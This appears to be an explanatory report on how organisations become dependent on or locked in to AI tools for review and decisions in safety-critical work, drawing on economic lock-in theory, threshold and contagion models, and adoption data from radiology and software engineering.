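# Organisational lock-in to AI tools for review and decisions in safety-critical work

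## What is lock-in to an AI tool, and how would one recognise it?

An organisation is locked in to an AI tool when it keeps relying on the tool after the tool's original advantage has gone, because returning to the earlier way of working has become difficult or expensive. Economists developed the idea to explain why whole markets stay with one technology. Management researchers later applied it to single organisations, and a few writers have recently applied it to AI. Lock-in matters most in safety-critical work, where an error can cause death, serious injury or major damage.

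Breast screening at Capio S:t Göran, a hospital in Stockholm, is an example. Traditionally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, which ran from April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system assessed the same examinations so that researchers could compare different combinations of readers (Karolinska Institutet, 2023). Among 55,581 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers and one radiologist with AI found 261, according to Healthcare in Europe. The radiologist with AI also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 1,556 against 1,629. The hospital then replaced one of its two readers with AI. A year later the arrangement was still in place, according to Imaging Technology News (2024), which relied on an announcement from Lunit, the company that makes the software.

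The work in that reading room includes screening, review and decision support. Screening means sorting many cases to find the few that need a closer look. Review means a second check on a judgement or piece of work, which is roughly what the second reader provides. Decision support means advice to a person who then decides. The AI also provides this when a radiologist weighs its finding before recalling a woman.

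People use "locked in" to describe at least four situations, and a hospital can be in one of them without the others. The mildest is heavy use, such as having AI read every mammogram. A hospital that does this might still be able to return quickly to two human readers without trouble, so heavy use alone doesn't show what would happen if the tool stopped. Dependence means that performance falls materially when the tool is unavailable. For example, when the server fails, the queue grows or the remaining radiologist misses more cancers. Dependence can be sensible, as it is with a hospital's electricity supply.

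Vendor lock-in is difficulty in leaving one supplier's product. A hospital might be bound to Lunit by contract while its radiologists can still read in pairs, or it might be able to replace Lunit with a competitor in a month but be unable to work without AI. Lock-in to AI is dependence that persists after the AI's advantage has gone. Suppose the hospital buys new mammography machines, the software does worse on their images, and a second radiologist would once again find more cancers than the AI does. The hospital is locked in if it keeps the AI anyway because its second readers have retired and nobody trained their successors. Both kinds of lock-in involve a switching cost, which is what an organisation must spend or lose to change tools (vendor lock-in) or to work without one (lock-in to AI).

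Some AI safety writers use "lock-in" for a much larger problem, the permanent entrenchment of a set of values or of a group in power. In *Organisation-Level Lock-In Risk Interventions*, for example, alamerton (2025) worries that a small group of people or AI agents could gain decision-making power and keep it indefinitely. That problem is separate from dependence on a tool, since a hospital can be unable to read mammograms without AI even where power is widely dispersed.

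### Arthur's model

The standard account of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which showed how a market can settle on an inferior technology even when every buyer chooses sensibly. The key assumption is increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. This happens because makers and users learn from experience, or because it is useful to have the same technology as others.

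An earlier version, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets the model out in full. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses technology A or B once and for good. Half of them, type R, have a natural preference for A. The other half, type S, prefer B. Each adopter's payoff is its own liking for the technology plus a bonus for every earlier adopter. With invented numbers, and hospitals choosing between two AI tools for reading mammograms, the payoffs might look like this, where nA and nB are the numbers of hospitals already using each tool:

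| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| R-hospital | 10 + 2nA | 5 + 2nB |
| S-hospital | 5 + 2nA | 10 + 2nB |

At first, every hospital chooses the tool it prefers. There is a one-in-eight chance that the first three to arrive are all R-hospitals. If they are, tool A is now worth 5 + 6 = 11 to an S-hospital and tool B only 10, so the next S-hospital chooses A against its own preference, as does every S-hospital after it. Once either tool leads by three, every later hospital chooses it. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead by one in either direction, and it takes nine arrivals on average for either tool to lead by three.

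Each tool has an even chance of winning in this example. If the S-hospitals had a milder preference and initially valued A at 9 instead of 5, they would choose A once it led by one, and A would win three times in four. B would still win one time in four, so an observer who knew every payoff in the table could give the odds but not predict the winner with certainty.

Lock-in also gets harder to undo as more hospitals adopt tool A. Just after the market tips, tool A is worth 11 to the next S-hospital and tool B is worth 10, so a subsidy of two points would bring that hospital back to tool B. Ten adopters later, tool A is worth 31 to it, and the subsidy would have to exceed 21.

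Arthur draws four properties from the model. The outcome may be inefficient, small incentives cannot shift it, nobody can predict it from preferences and costs, and it depends on the order of minor early events. Under constant or diminishing returns, the outcome is predictable and does not depend on that order, because the accidents average out and the two technologies share the market about equally. Small incentives can change later choices only where returns diminish. He adds that if the gains from learning run out, so that returns level off, both technologies can survive. This matters for AI tools because the tenth hospital to adopt a tool probably makes it better for the eleventh, but the five-hundredth is unlikely to add as much.

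The model describes adopters who choose between technologies and never reconsider, so it is closer to a theory of competition between tools than of lock-in to AI. It can be extended by letting option B stand for reading without AI. Unaided reading plausibly has increasing returns too, since radiologists who read in pairs learn from one another and can train newcomers. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) makes a broadly similar extension, in which users choose between delegating a task to AI and verifying its output, that is, checking it against independent evidence before acting on it. Delegation that suits each user can lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best individually but all end up worse off, here with lower shared standards of knowledge. This result is also theoretical and has not been tested in the field.

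### Path dependence inside an organisation

In a hospital, unlike a market, managers can order a change, and most staff did not choose the tool. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, reworked the theory of path dependence for organisations. They complain that writers use the term for any influence of the past on the present, which makes it true of everything. They define it more narrowly, as a rigid and potentially inefficient pattern of action that grew out of the unintended consequences of earlier decisions through positive feedback.

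Lock-in develops in three phases. In the preformation phase, the organisation has a wide choice, though its habits and culture already influence that choice. In the formation phase, a decision has set off a self-reinforcing process that narrows the options. In the lock-in phase, one pattern dominates and even newcomers must adopt it. Sydow and colleagues allow that staff keep some room for variation, so they describe this phase as a corridor rather than a single track.

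They name four mechanisms that can drive the narrowing, and each has a counterpart in a screening clinic. Coordination effects arise because a shared routine works better the more people follow it. Once the rota allots one reader to each scan, a radiologist who insists on a colleague's second opinion holds everyone up. Complementarity means that practices are worth more together than apart, as when the AI, the staffing budget and the booking system all come to fit one another. Learning effects make the familiar method cheaper and more accurate with repetition, so any alternative looks worse by comparison. (Some researchers also use models to ask whether the loss of unaided skill could trap an organisation by itself.) Under the fourth mechanism, adaptive expectations, staff take up what they expect their colleagues to take up, partly for fear of looking like outsiders.

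The way out of lock-in depends on its cause. If people keep using a tool because others do, managers may be able to break the lock-in by convincing everyone that the others will switch too. Lock-in from learning effects is harder to reverse because the alternative needs time, and probably a subsidy, to catch up.

According to Sydow and colleagues, a researcher who claims path dependence must show a persistent pattern, a better alternative that the organisation cannot pursue, at least one self-reinforcing mechanism, and the event that set it off. Without such a mechanism, the researcher must drop the claim. Sunk cost is not enough to support it, and neither is a project that managers keep funding to save face, because such a project fails from the start, whereas a path begins with success.

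In a later article, *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) distinguish lock-in, which is the loss of flexibility, from what they call a rationality shift, the moment when changed circumstances make a beneficial pattern harmful. The clinic with the retired readers has been through both. A clinic that has lost its second readers while the AI is still the better choice is locked in but has not yet been harmed by it. The article also says that path dependence is the exception among organisational processes, which is a reason not to assume it in every case.

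### The objection that the product may simply be good

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that most alleged lock-in is not lock-in. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three kinds of persistence: persistence that does no harm, persistence that people regret but could not have foreseen, and persistence despite a better option that people knew about and could have had. They argue that only the third is a failure, and that people too often mistake evidence for the first two for evidence of the third.

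Liebowitz and Margolis challenge one of Arthur's examples. Technology A pays its first adopter 10 and technology B pays 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after thirty adoptions. In Arthur's account, everyone picks A and no one discovers B. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the outcome depends on what the adopters know. If adopters can see the payoffs and expect a large market, they will choose B. If only B's owner can see the payoffs, the owner has a reason to subsidise early adopters and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with a hundred adopters to come, B's owner could afford 2,090 in inducements and A's owner only 1,450.

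Their history of the video recorder supports the same point. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Rival VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977 with four hours of recording time, compared with Betamax's two, and were outselling it within months. Betamax's head start did not lock buyers in, because VHS offered the longer recording time they wanted.

This objection applies strongly to breast screening. The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, enrolled more than 100,000 women. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses of the trial found 44% less screen-reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, and that the final results showed fewer aggressive and advanced cancers between screening rounds. A hospital that keeps a tool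 like that for ten years is behaving sensibly. Long use, even universal use, is not evidence of lock-in while the tool remains the better option.

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999), the economic historian Paul David, whose account of the QWERTY keyboard made path dependence famous, argues that his critics' test is circular. They infer that no better arrangement was available from the fact that nobody profited by switching to one. This assumes that markets correct their own failures, which is the point in dispute. What is profitable for a single firm, given its history, may also differ from what would be best for everyone. He says that to establish path dependence, a researcher should show that several stable paths were open and that the choice among them depended little on the consequences that now matter.

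Part of the disagreement is over the definition of lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reserve the term for cases where a better option exists, people know of it, and switching would not cost much. By that standard, the clinic with the retired readers is not locked in if training new ones would cost more than the extra cancers found are worth, because it should then stay with the AI. But adopting the AI created that training cost, and if nobody counted it at the time, adoption looked cheaper than it was. A hospital's budget also leaves out much of the harm a missed cancer does to the patient. Public hospitals and armies also face less of the competitive pressure that drove Betamax from the market, and Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that less is known about path dependence outside markets.

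### Three signs

The objection sets a fair standard, and together with the two theories it suggests what an investigator should look for.

One sign of lock-in is that an organisation keeps using a tool after its advantage has gone. Capio S:t Göran adopted AI after a trial in which the AI and one radiologist found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. Suppose that ten years later, in a comparable group of women, the AI and one radiologist find 245, while two of the hospital's remaining radiologists, long out of practice at reading without AI, find 235. The AI still leads by ten cancers, but only because the radiologists have lost skill, since two practised readers would find 250, as they did in the trial. The tool should therefore be compared with unaided performance, meaning how well people do the task without the tool, either at the time of adoption or at a hospital that never gave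 up double reading. Even if that comparison shows that the advantage has gone, the hospital may not be locked in, because it may simply not have noticed the decline.

Another sign is that returning to the earlier way of working gets harder the longer the tool is used, as one would expect if lock-in reinforces itself. Any lasting choice is somewhat hard to reverse, and this is ordinary if the difficulty stays the same. Cancelling a software contract, for example, may well cost about as much in year five as in year one. At a clinic, one could count every two years how many radiologists are still practised in double reading and how many months it would take to train the missing ones. A national shortage of radiologists would also increase the training needed, so the count means little without the same count at hospitals that never adopted AI.

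The third sign is that similar organisations with different histories stay different. For example, one of two matched clinics might take up AI during a staff shortage that the other escaped. If only present conditions matter, the two should become alike after the shortage ends. If they still differ years later, with the same tools, prices and supply of staff, the system is probably bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same conditions: low AI use with high skill, and high AI use with low skill. In that case it also shows hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change in conditions does not undo its effect. European guidelines recommend two radiologists for each mammogram, according to ecancer, so both kinds of clinic should exist side by side for a while. This sign is the hardest to establish, because no two hospitals match exactly and an enthusiastic head of department could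 explain why a clinic both adopted AI and kept using it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that AI lock-in is already under way for individuals, societies and nations. By lock-in they mean excessive reliance that causes deskilling (the loss of existing skills), weakens people's capacity to function independently, and leaves systems vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. Most of this is dependence rather than lock-in, because it can happen while the tool still outperforms the old method. They draw on detailed scenarios, from the decay of individual skill to national infrastructure failure. Such scenarios can make a mechanism plausible, but showing that it is already happening takes measurements. Evidence of dependence could come from tests of unaided performance in the same organisations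 before and after adoption, or from records of how they coped with outages. Evidence of lock-in would require organisations that kept a tool after it had stopped beating the old method, repeated measurements of the cost of going back, and comparable organisations that took another route. Forced removals, such as the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude, could supply some of those cost figures.

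## How does a tool spread from a few users to a whole organisation?

People start using an AI tool because a manager told them to, because it suits their work, or because their colleagues use it. Imitation matters most for lock-in, because every new user gives the remaining non-users another reason to join. This is the kind of self-reinforcing mechanism that Sydow and colleagues require. Sociologists have modelled this kind of imitation since the 1970s, at first to explain riots and strikes.

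### Granovetter's threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes people who must choose between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, when the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have joined. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act first. For example, a reviewer with a threshold of 0 tries a new AI tool before any colleague has, while one with a threshold of 60 waits until 60 colleagues use it, perhaps because she fears taking the blame alone if it misses something.

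Let r(t) be the share of the group using the tool at time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. In the next round, the users will be exactly those people whose thresholds the current users have reached:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

Use stops changing when F(r) = r. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

Suppose each of 100 reviewers will adopt a tool once a certain number of colleagues use it, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The reviewer with threshold 0 starts, the reviewer with threshold 1 follows, then the reviewer with threshold 2, and after 100 rounds everyone uses the tool. If the reviewer with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first reviewer would still start but nobody would follow, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

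The two departments have almost identical staff, but one has 100 users and the other has one because of a gap in the distribution of thresholds. A manager who saw these numbers would probably conclude that the first department had enthusiastic staff and the second had rejected the tool, an inference Granovetter warns against.

Chance in hiring can create such gaps. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a large profession, and people are assigned to departments at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of groups of 100 would have no one with a threshold of 0, so nobody would start using the tool. In another 14%, one person would start and no one would follow. The tool would therefore get at most one user in about half of departments this size, but would spread widely in some others. This makes lock-in harder to identify, because two matched clinics could differ for years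 as a result of who happened to work there in the first month.

### How several fixed points produce hysteresis

A cascade is unusually fragile when thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with an average threshold of 25. When the thresholds cluster tightly around that average, only a handful of people end up using the tool. As the thresholds spread out, the final number of users rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

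A plot of F(x) against x, with the diagonal line F(x) = x added, shows why the jump happens. Each point where the curve crosses the diagonal is a fixed point. Where the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it, the crossing is a resting point, and use returns to it after a small disturbance. Where the curve passes from below to above, the crossing is a tipping point. Use falls if it starts slightly below this point and grows if it starts slightly above. The jump happens when the low resting point and the tipping point merge and vanish, leaving only the resting point near 100.

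Granovetter followed groups that began with no users. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* recounts that, at about the same time, the economist Thomas Schelling looked for all the levels of use at which a group could settle and found that there may be several. Hysteresis, where the level a group settles at depends on where it started, becomes visible when the same group starts once with no users and once with everyone using the tool.

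The table below does this for 100 reviewers whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 10. It assumes that a better tool lowers everyone's threshold, because people need less reassurance to use it. It also assumes that reviewers reconsider every round and drop the tool if too few colleagues still use it.

| Average threshold | Final users, starting from none | Final users, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
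| 21 (best tool) | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 75 | 0 | 99 |
| 80 (worst tool) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the department starts with no users and an average threshold of 25. One person takes up the tool and nobody follows. An update then improves the tool, and the average threshold falls to 21. Use rises slowly to 8 people over eleven rounds, then to 10, 15, 26, 70 and 100 in the next five. A manager watching the slow growth would have little warning of the rapid growth that follows. If the update later turns out to be faulty and the average returns to 25, all 100 people keep using the tool, because each of them still sees far more users than they need. Use collapses only when the average rises above about 79.

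The department therefore has two thresholds for the benefit of AI. Above the adoption threshold, a group of non-users takes up the tool, because the benefit is high enough to bring the average personal threshold down to about 21. Below the return threshold, which is lower, a group of users gives the tool up, because the average personal threshold has risen to about 79. Between the two, the department is bistable, meaning that it stays in whichever state it is already in.

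The gap is this wide because the reviewers are so alike. With a standard deviation of 20, the limits are at averages of roughly 35 and 65. Above a standard deviation of about 40, the curve crosses the diagonal only once and there is no hysteresis. A department with both strong sceptics and strong enthusiasts therefore adopts the tool after a smaller improvement, and drops it after a smaller decline, than one where everybody thinks alike.

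### Complex contagion

In the simple threshold model, everyone can see what everyone else does. Granovetter knew this was unrealistic and let some people count for more. For example, a reviewer might be willing to use a tool once half of a group of 100 use it, but only 48 do. She knows 20 of the group and counts each of them twice. If 15 of those 20 use the tool, she counts 63 users out of 120, or 52.5%, and starts using it. Friendship can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter and his collaborators simulated friendships among 100 people with thresholds of 0 to 99, the most common result for most settings was one participant, instead of the 100 in the simple model.

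*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) focuses on how ties between people are arranged. A simple contagion, such as a cold or news of a football score, can spread through contact with a single carrier. A complex contagion requires contact with several different adopters, so a radiologist who hears the same enthusiast praise an AI tool ten times still has only one of the sources needed.

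Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources before adopting something. Some innovations put a greater burden on early adopters than on late ones. Some lack credibility until several people vouch for them, and some look illegitimate until enough people take part. Emotion can also build up in a crowd. Credibility and legitimacy seem the most relevant to a reading room, where a doctor may have to justify a missed tumour by pointing to what other doctors do.

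In a small network, twelve reviewers sit in a circle, numbered like the hours on a clock, and each talks to the two nearest colleagues on either side. Reviewer 3, for example, talks to reviewers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Reviewers 1 and 2 start using the tool. If each of the others adopts it once at least one contact uses it, all twelve use it after three rounds.

If each person adopts the tool only once two of their contacts use it, the reviewers at 3 and 12 join in the first round, because both talk to 1 and 2. The reviewer at 4 talks to 2 but not to 1, and so joins in the second round, once 3 is also using the tool. The reviewer at 11, on the other side, joins in the same round. Two more people join in each round, so everyone is using the tool after five rounds.

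A long tie replaces a short one when the reviewer at 1 stops talking to 3 and starts talking to 7, on the far side of the clock. The reviewer at 2 then makes the same kind of switch, from 12 to 8.

| Ties | One adopting contact needed | Two adopting contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| All local | Everyone after 3 rounds | Everyone after 5 rounds |
| 1 talks to 7 instead of 3 | Everyone after 2 rounds | Everyone after 8 rounds |
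| Also, 2 talks to 8 instead of 12 | Everyone after 2 rounds | Stops at the first 2 users |

The long ties speed up simple contagion because they carry it directly to people it hasn't yet reached. They block complex contagion because 7 and 8 each hear from only one user, while 3 and 12 have lost the second contact that would have persuaded them. Complex contagion needs what Centola and Macy call a wide bridge, meaning several ties between two groups, so that people in the second group see more than one adopter. Close colleagues tend to form wide bridges, but *Complex contagions* (2022), a review chapter, notes that they also form between distant groups on social media. A supplier who wants a tool to catch on would therefore do better with five users in one department than with one user in each of five hospitals.

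This conclusion depends on nobody ever adopting early. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that long ties help again if people occasionally adopt below their threshold. On the clock, suppose the reviewer at 7 adopts the tool after hearing only from 1. The reviewer at 8 now has two adopting contacts, 7 and 2, and adopts it too. The reviewers at 7 and 8 then persuade 6 and 9, and the stalled cascade goes on to reach everyone.

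Centola tested the original idea in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's contacts were largely in contact with each other. In the random networks, long ties to distant parts of the network replaced most of that overlap. Everyone in a matched pair of networks had the same number of contacts, all anonymous "health buddies", and received a message whenever one of them registered for a health forum. Registration spread roughly four times as fast in the clustered networks and reached about 54% of people on average, compared with about 38% in the random ones. Popular accounts can make the contrast sound starker, as when SUE Behavioural Design's *Damon Centola's theory of change* describes the behaviour as spreading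 almost exclusively in the clustered network.

Centola built the networks himself, so friendship and shared tastes can't explain the difference. This makes the experiment unusually good evidence that the shape of a network affects whether people adopt something. But registering for a forum is free and endangers no one. A doctor deciding whether to trust software with a diagnosis may need far more reassurance than a second message, or may ignore colleagues and read the trial results.

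### The "cognitive virus" model

Solé, Ruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, apply the mathematics of epidemics to language models. They divide a population into three groups. Uncoupled people use language models little or not at all. Autonomous users rely on them regularly but can still reason, check the output and work without help. Persistently dependent users have delegated so much to them that they lose competence without them.

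Primary's *Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (2026) explains that people move at different rates between being uncoupled from a tool, using it regularly and depending on it. Peers, marketing and institutional mandates turn uncoupled people into regular users. Regular users may give up the tool, or become dependent as delegating becomes a habit. Dependent users can recover through training, or through rules and software that force them to think.

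The tipping points in this model come from collective reinforcement. Independent work is easier to sustain when most people around you also do it, because schools and workplaces then reward it and give people practice. As fewer people work independently, that support weakens and the rest find it harder to continue. The population has two stable states when this reinforcement is stronger than the natural rate at which people abandon the technology. In an ordinary epidemic model with fixed rates, use would rise smoothly once transmission outpaced recovery.

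A single equation, simpler than the three-group model, reproduces this condition. Let x be the share of people who rely on the tool:

rate of change of x = βx(1 − x) − γx − αx(1 − x)²

The first term represents the tool's spread through contact between users and non-users, at a rate set by β. The second represents users giving up the tool on their own, at rate γ. The third represents non-users drawing users back to unaided work, an effect of strength α that fades quickly as non-users become scarce.

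With γ = 1 and α = 4, zero use and heavy use are both stable when β is between 4 and 5. At β = 4.5, use dies out if it starts below 18% and climbs to 70% if it starts above. Once β rises just past 5, even a few users are enough to take use to about 75% of the population. Cutting β back to 4.9 then lowers use only to 74%, and use doesn't collapse until β falls below 4. If α were smaller than γ, there would be no range of β where both states are stable, and use would grow smoothly from zero as β rises.

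It is unclear how much of this applies to a hospital. The paper offers a framework without data, as ČT24's *Vědci z Harvardu připodobňují šíření umělé inteligence k šíření viru* points out, so nobody yet knows whether reinforcement among real colleagues is strong enough to put them in the bistable range. According to News Millenium's *Científicos modelan los LLM como un "virus cognitivo"* (2026), the researchers also describe the loss of competence as an illustrative assumption, and accept that people who use a language model as a support might keep their abilities or even improve them.

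Solé also told Primary that he would be cautious about applying the dependent category to work that always involves tools, such as programming, navigation and scientific work. Much safety-critical work also always involves tools. Radiologists, for example, always use a machine to read a scan, so the useful question is which abilities the hospital still has reason to preserve.

### Evidence from doctors and programmers

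Coleman, Katz and Menzel's *Medical Innovation* (1966), the classic field study of social contagion at work, examined how doctors in four Illinois cities took up the antibiotic tetracycline in the 1950s. The researchers asked doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice, discussion and friendship, and used pharmacy records to find out when each doctor first prescribed the drug. Doctors with more ties to colleagues generally adopted it sooner, which the researchers took as a sign that use spread from doctor to doctor. Centola and Macy cite the study as evidence that doctors wait to adopt an innovation until they have seen colleagues use it.

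*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reanalysed the data on the same doctors and accounted for the drug companies' advertising, which the original analysis had left out. The apparent contagion between colleagues then disappeared. The companies had been promoting tetracycline to all of the doctors while it spread, and the model without advertising had attributed the effect of that promotion to colleagues' influence.

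Much better data now exists for AI tools, though it comes from software engineers rather than doctors. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026 as they gained access to Copilot CLI, an AI agent that writes and runs code from the command line. For each engineer and week, the researchers recorded which colleagues had used the tool in the previous fourteen days. They estimated the odds that someone who had never used it would try it, controlling for the week, division, seniority, past coding activity and past use of AI.

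| Colleagues using the tool | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of sticking with it |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of those who share a manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's own manager | +82% | +22% |
| At least a quarter of regular code-review partners | +54% | Rose similarly |

Each figure compares the engineer with one who had no such colleagues using the tool. "Sticking with it" means using it on at least five of the first fourteen days. Changes in odds overstate changes in probability somewhat. If an engineer without such colleagues had a 5% chance of trying the tool in a given week (an invented figure), a 216% increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 14%.

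This association is large, but the study can't establish that it reflects influence, as Henley (2026) concludes in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to cluster together, and that a manager's use may come with an explicit or implicit instruction to use the tool.

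The relative strength of the associations is another reason to doubt that influence accounts for all of the 216%, though it may well account for part of it. Code-review partners regularly read each other's work, so if engineers learned about the tool by watching colleagues use it, those partners should matter most. The strongest association was instead with people who share a manager's manager. Many of them may rarely work together, but they share a budget, a type of product and a boss who may have told them all to try the tool.

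### What else looks like contagion

When managers tell staff to use a tool, the resulting uptake can be mistaken for peer influence. Suppose colleagues have no influence on whether anyone at a hospital starts using the tool. In department A, the head has told staff to use it, and 10% of the remaining non-users start each week. In department B, the head has said nothing, and 1% start each week. After four weeks, 34% of department A uses the tool, compared with 4% of department B. In the fifth week, a non-user in department A, where more colleagues use the tool, is ten times as likely to start as one in department B. An analyst who didn't know about the instruction would wrongly attribute this difference to a strong peer effect.

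Marketing that reaches some groups more than others can also make a tool seem to spread from person to person. According to Henley, a newsletter posted on toilet walls at Google got developers to try new tools. If the newsletter went up in only some buildings, people in those buildings would start using a tool at about the same time, as though they had picked it up from each other.

Similar people may adopt a tool together without any outside push, even if they never speak to each other. Radiologists who like new technology may choose to work at the same hospital, and engineers on the same kind of project have the same use for an AI agent. Controls for seniority and past behaviour help account for this similarity, but they can't capture every reason why people end up in the same team.

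The surest way to tell whether colleagues influence uptake of a tool is to randomly assign who sees what, as Centola did. A hospital group could give early access to randomly chosen radiologists in some departments, then compare uptake among their colleagues with uptake in departments where nobody had early access. If management sent everyone the same instructions, any difference should come from the influence of the radiologists with early access.

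### When management chooses the tool

In safety-critical work, staff often have no say in whether the tool arrives. Capio S:t Göran replaced one of its two readers with AI, which left radiologists there little chance to see how colleagues used it before working with it themselves. Microsoft let engineers choose whether to try Copilot CLI, but it controlled which tools were available. Soon after the period studied by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the company announced that most engineers would lose their licences for a rival tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, and should move to Copilot CLI. The researchers ended their analysis before then, partly because engineers who were told to switch would have looked like spontaneous adopters.

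Thresholds may still matter after a mandate ends. In the department with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, use stops at one person if everyone is free to choose. The tipping point is about 14 users, so if a manager requires 15 people to use the tool for a trial and then lifts the requirement, use still spreads to everyone. A temporary order can therefore have a permanent effect, and someone who examined the department later might think everyone had chosen the tool freely.

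A mandate also doesn't determine how people use the tool. In the terms of Solé and colleagues, it moves everyone out of the uncoupled group at once, but each person may remain an autonomous user or become a dependent one. A radiologist can study every image before looking at the AI's finding, or glance at the finding and move on. Colleagues could influence that choice in the way Granovetter describes, since the one person who still studies every image looks slow once the rest have stopped. Hila argues that institutional norms can counter this kind of shift toward dependence by committing users to a higher standard than they would choose alone.

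So in these organisations, contagion may affect how people rely on the tool more than whether it is installed. This is a conjecture, but hospitals could test it. Many systems record how long radiologists spend on each case and how often they overrule the AI. Rotas also move radiologists between groups of colleagues for reasons largely unrelated to their attitudes to AI. If reliance is contagious, a careful radiologist who joins a group that reads cases quickly should start to overrule the AI less often within a few months, even if the software and instructions stay the same.

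## How far have safety-critical organisations taken up AI for review and decisions?

A figure for AI uptake can mean that a tool is available, that staff use it regularly, or that the organisation depends on it, so that work no longer proceeds normally without it. Capio S:t Göran probably became dependent when AI replaced one of its two readers. Most published statistics measure availability, some measure regular use, and almost none measure dependence. The reliable ones come almost entirely from medicine.

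### Medical imaging

The most complete figures come from Britain, where the clinical director of every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Because they all replied, the results can't have been skewed by AI enthusiasts being more likely to respond. The college began collecting answers in September 2025 and found that 75% of departments used AI. In 58% it helped radiologists interpret scans, and in 26% it moved urgent scans up the queue. A year earlier, 69% of departments used AI, according to the college's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*.

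These figures count departments where somebody uses an AI tool, but don't measure how many radiologists look at its findings, or how often. The census also included a question about whether AI had changed the workload, which comes closer to measuring dependence. Among departments that used AI to interpret scans, 13% said the workload had fallen, 15% said it had risen, and nearly three-quarters saw no change. One radiologist said that AI slowed the reading of acute stroke scans, because the radiologist had to check its findings, often judged them wrong, and then had to explain this in the report.

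By contrast, about four in five cancer centres said they use AI to plan radiotherapy. The software outlines the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, and an oncologist checks the outlines. Most of these centres said it saves work. Multiplying the share of organisations that use a tool by the share of users who say it reduces their workload gives a rough estimate of the share in which AI does part of the work.

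| Use of AI | Departments or centres using it | Users who say it reduces workload | Share of all departments or centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting scans | 58% | 13% | 8% |
| Prioritising scans | 26% | 23% | 6% |
| Drafting radiology reports | 11% | 24% | 3% |
| Planning radiotherapy | 81% | 76% | 62% |

The time an AI tool saves is an imperfect guide to how much a hospital depends on it. A department that saves no time with a tool could probably switch it off and still clear its queue, but it might miss more cancers. A centre that does save time might manage without the tool by paying for overtime. Radiotherapy planning is still the most likely place to find dependence in British hospitals. The American *ROECSG report* found a similar pattern of use, with 85% of its 80 respondents using AI, mainly for outlining. The respondents came from professional meetings and mailing lists, so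 they were probably more interested in AI than most, yet the report still described integration as "broad but shallow".

Records of actual use are rarer than surveys. Lynn Antonopoulos, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of a 20-centre network that used AI on nearly 400,000 scans between January 2021 and June 2025. Of the network's radiologists, 91% had used the tools. Turnaround was 16% faster for knee MRI and 33% faster for trauma X-rays. This is good evidence of large-scale use, although the 91% presumably counts any radiologist who used the tools even once.

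### Other clinical decisions

AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports American Medical Association figures showing that more than 81% of American physicians used AI in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The most common uses were summarising research and writing clinical notes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* reports a similar pattern among organisations, 79% of which used speech tools to write notes, while decision support mostly remained in pilots.

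Surveys that ask about decisions or frequency find much less use. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* surveyed doctors at a large American teaching hospital in August and September 2025. Of the 36 who used AI, only three often or always used it to list possible diagnoses, and only seven to choose tests or treatments. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 63% of 731 staff had used AI, but only 23% used it at least weekly. Among 57 acute-care clinicians in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 22 had used AI in practice and 16 did so at least weekly. The first and third samples are too small to represent a profession, but all three surveys suggest that regular use is well below what the headline figures imply.

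### Sectors without sound figures

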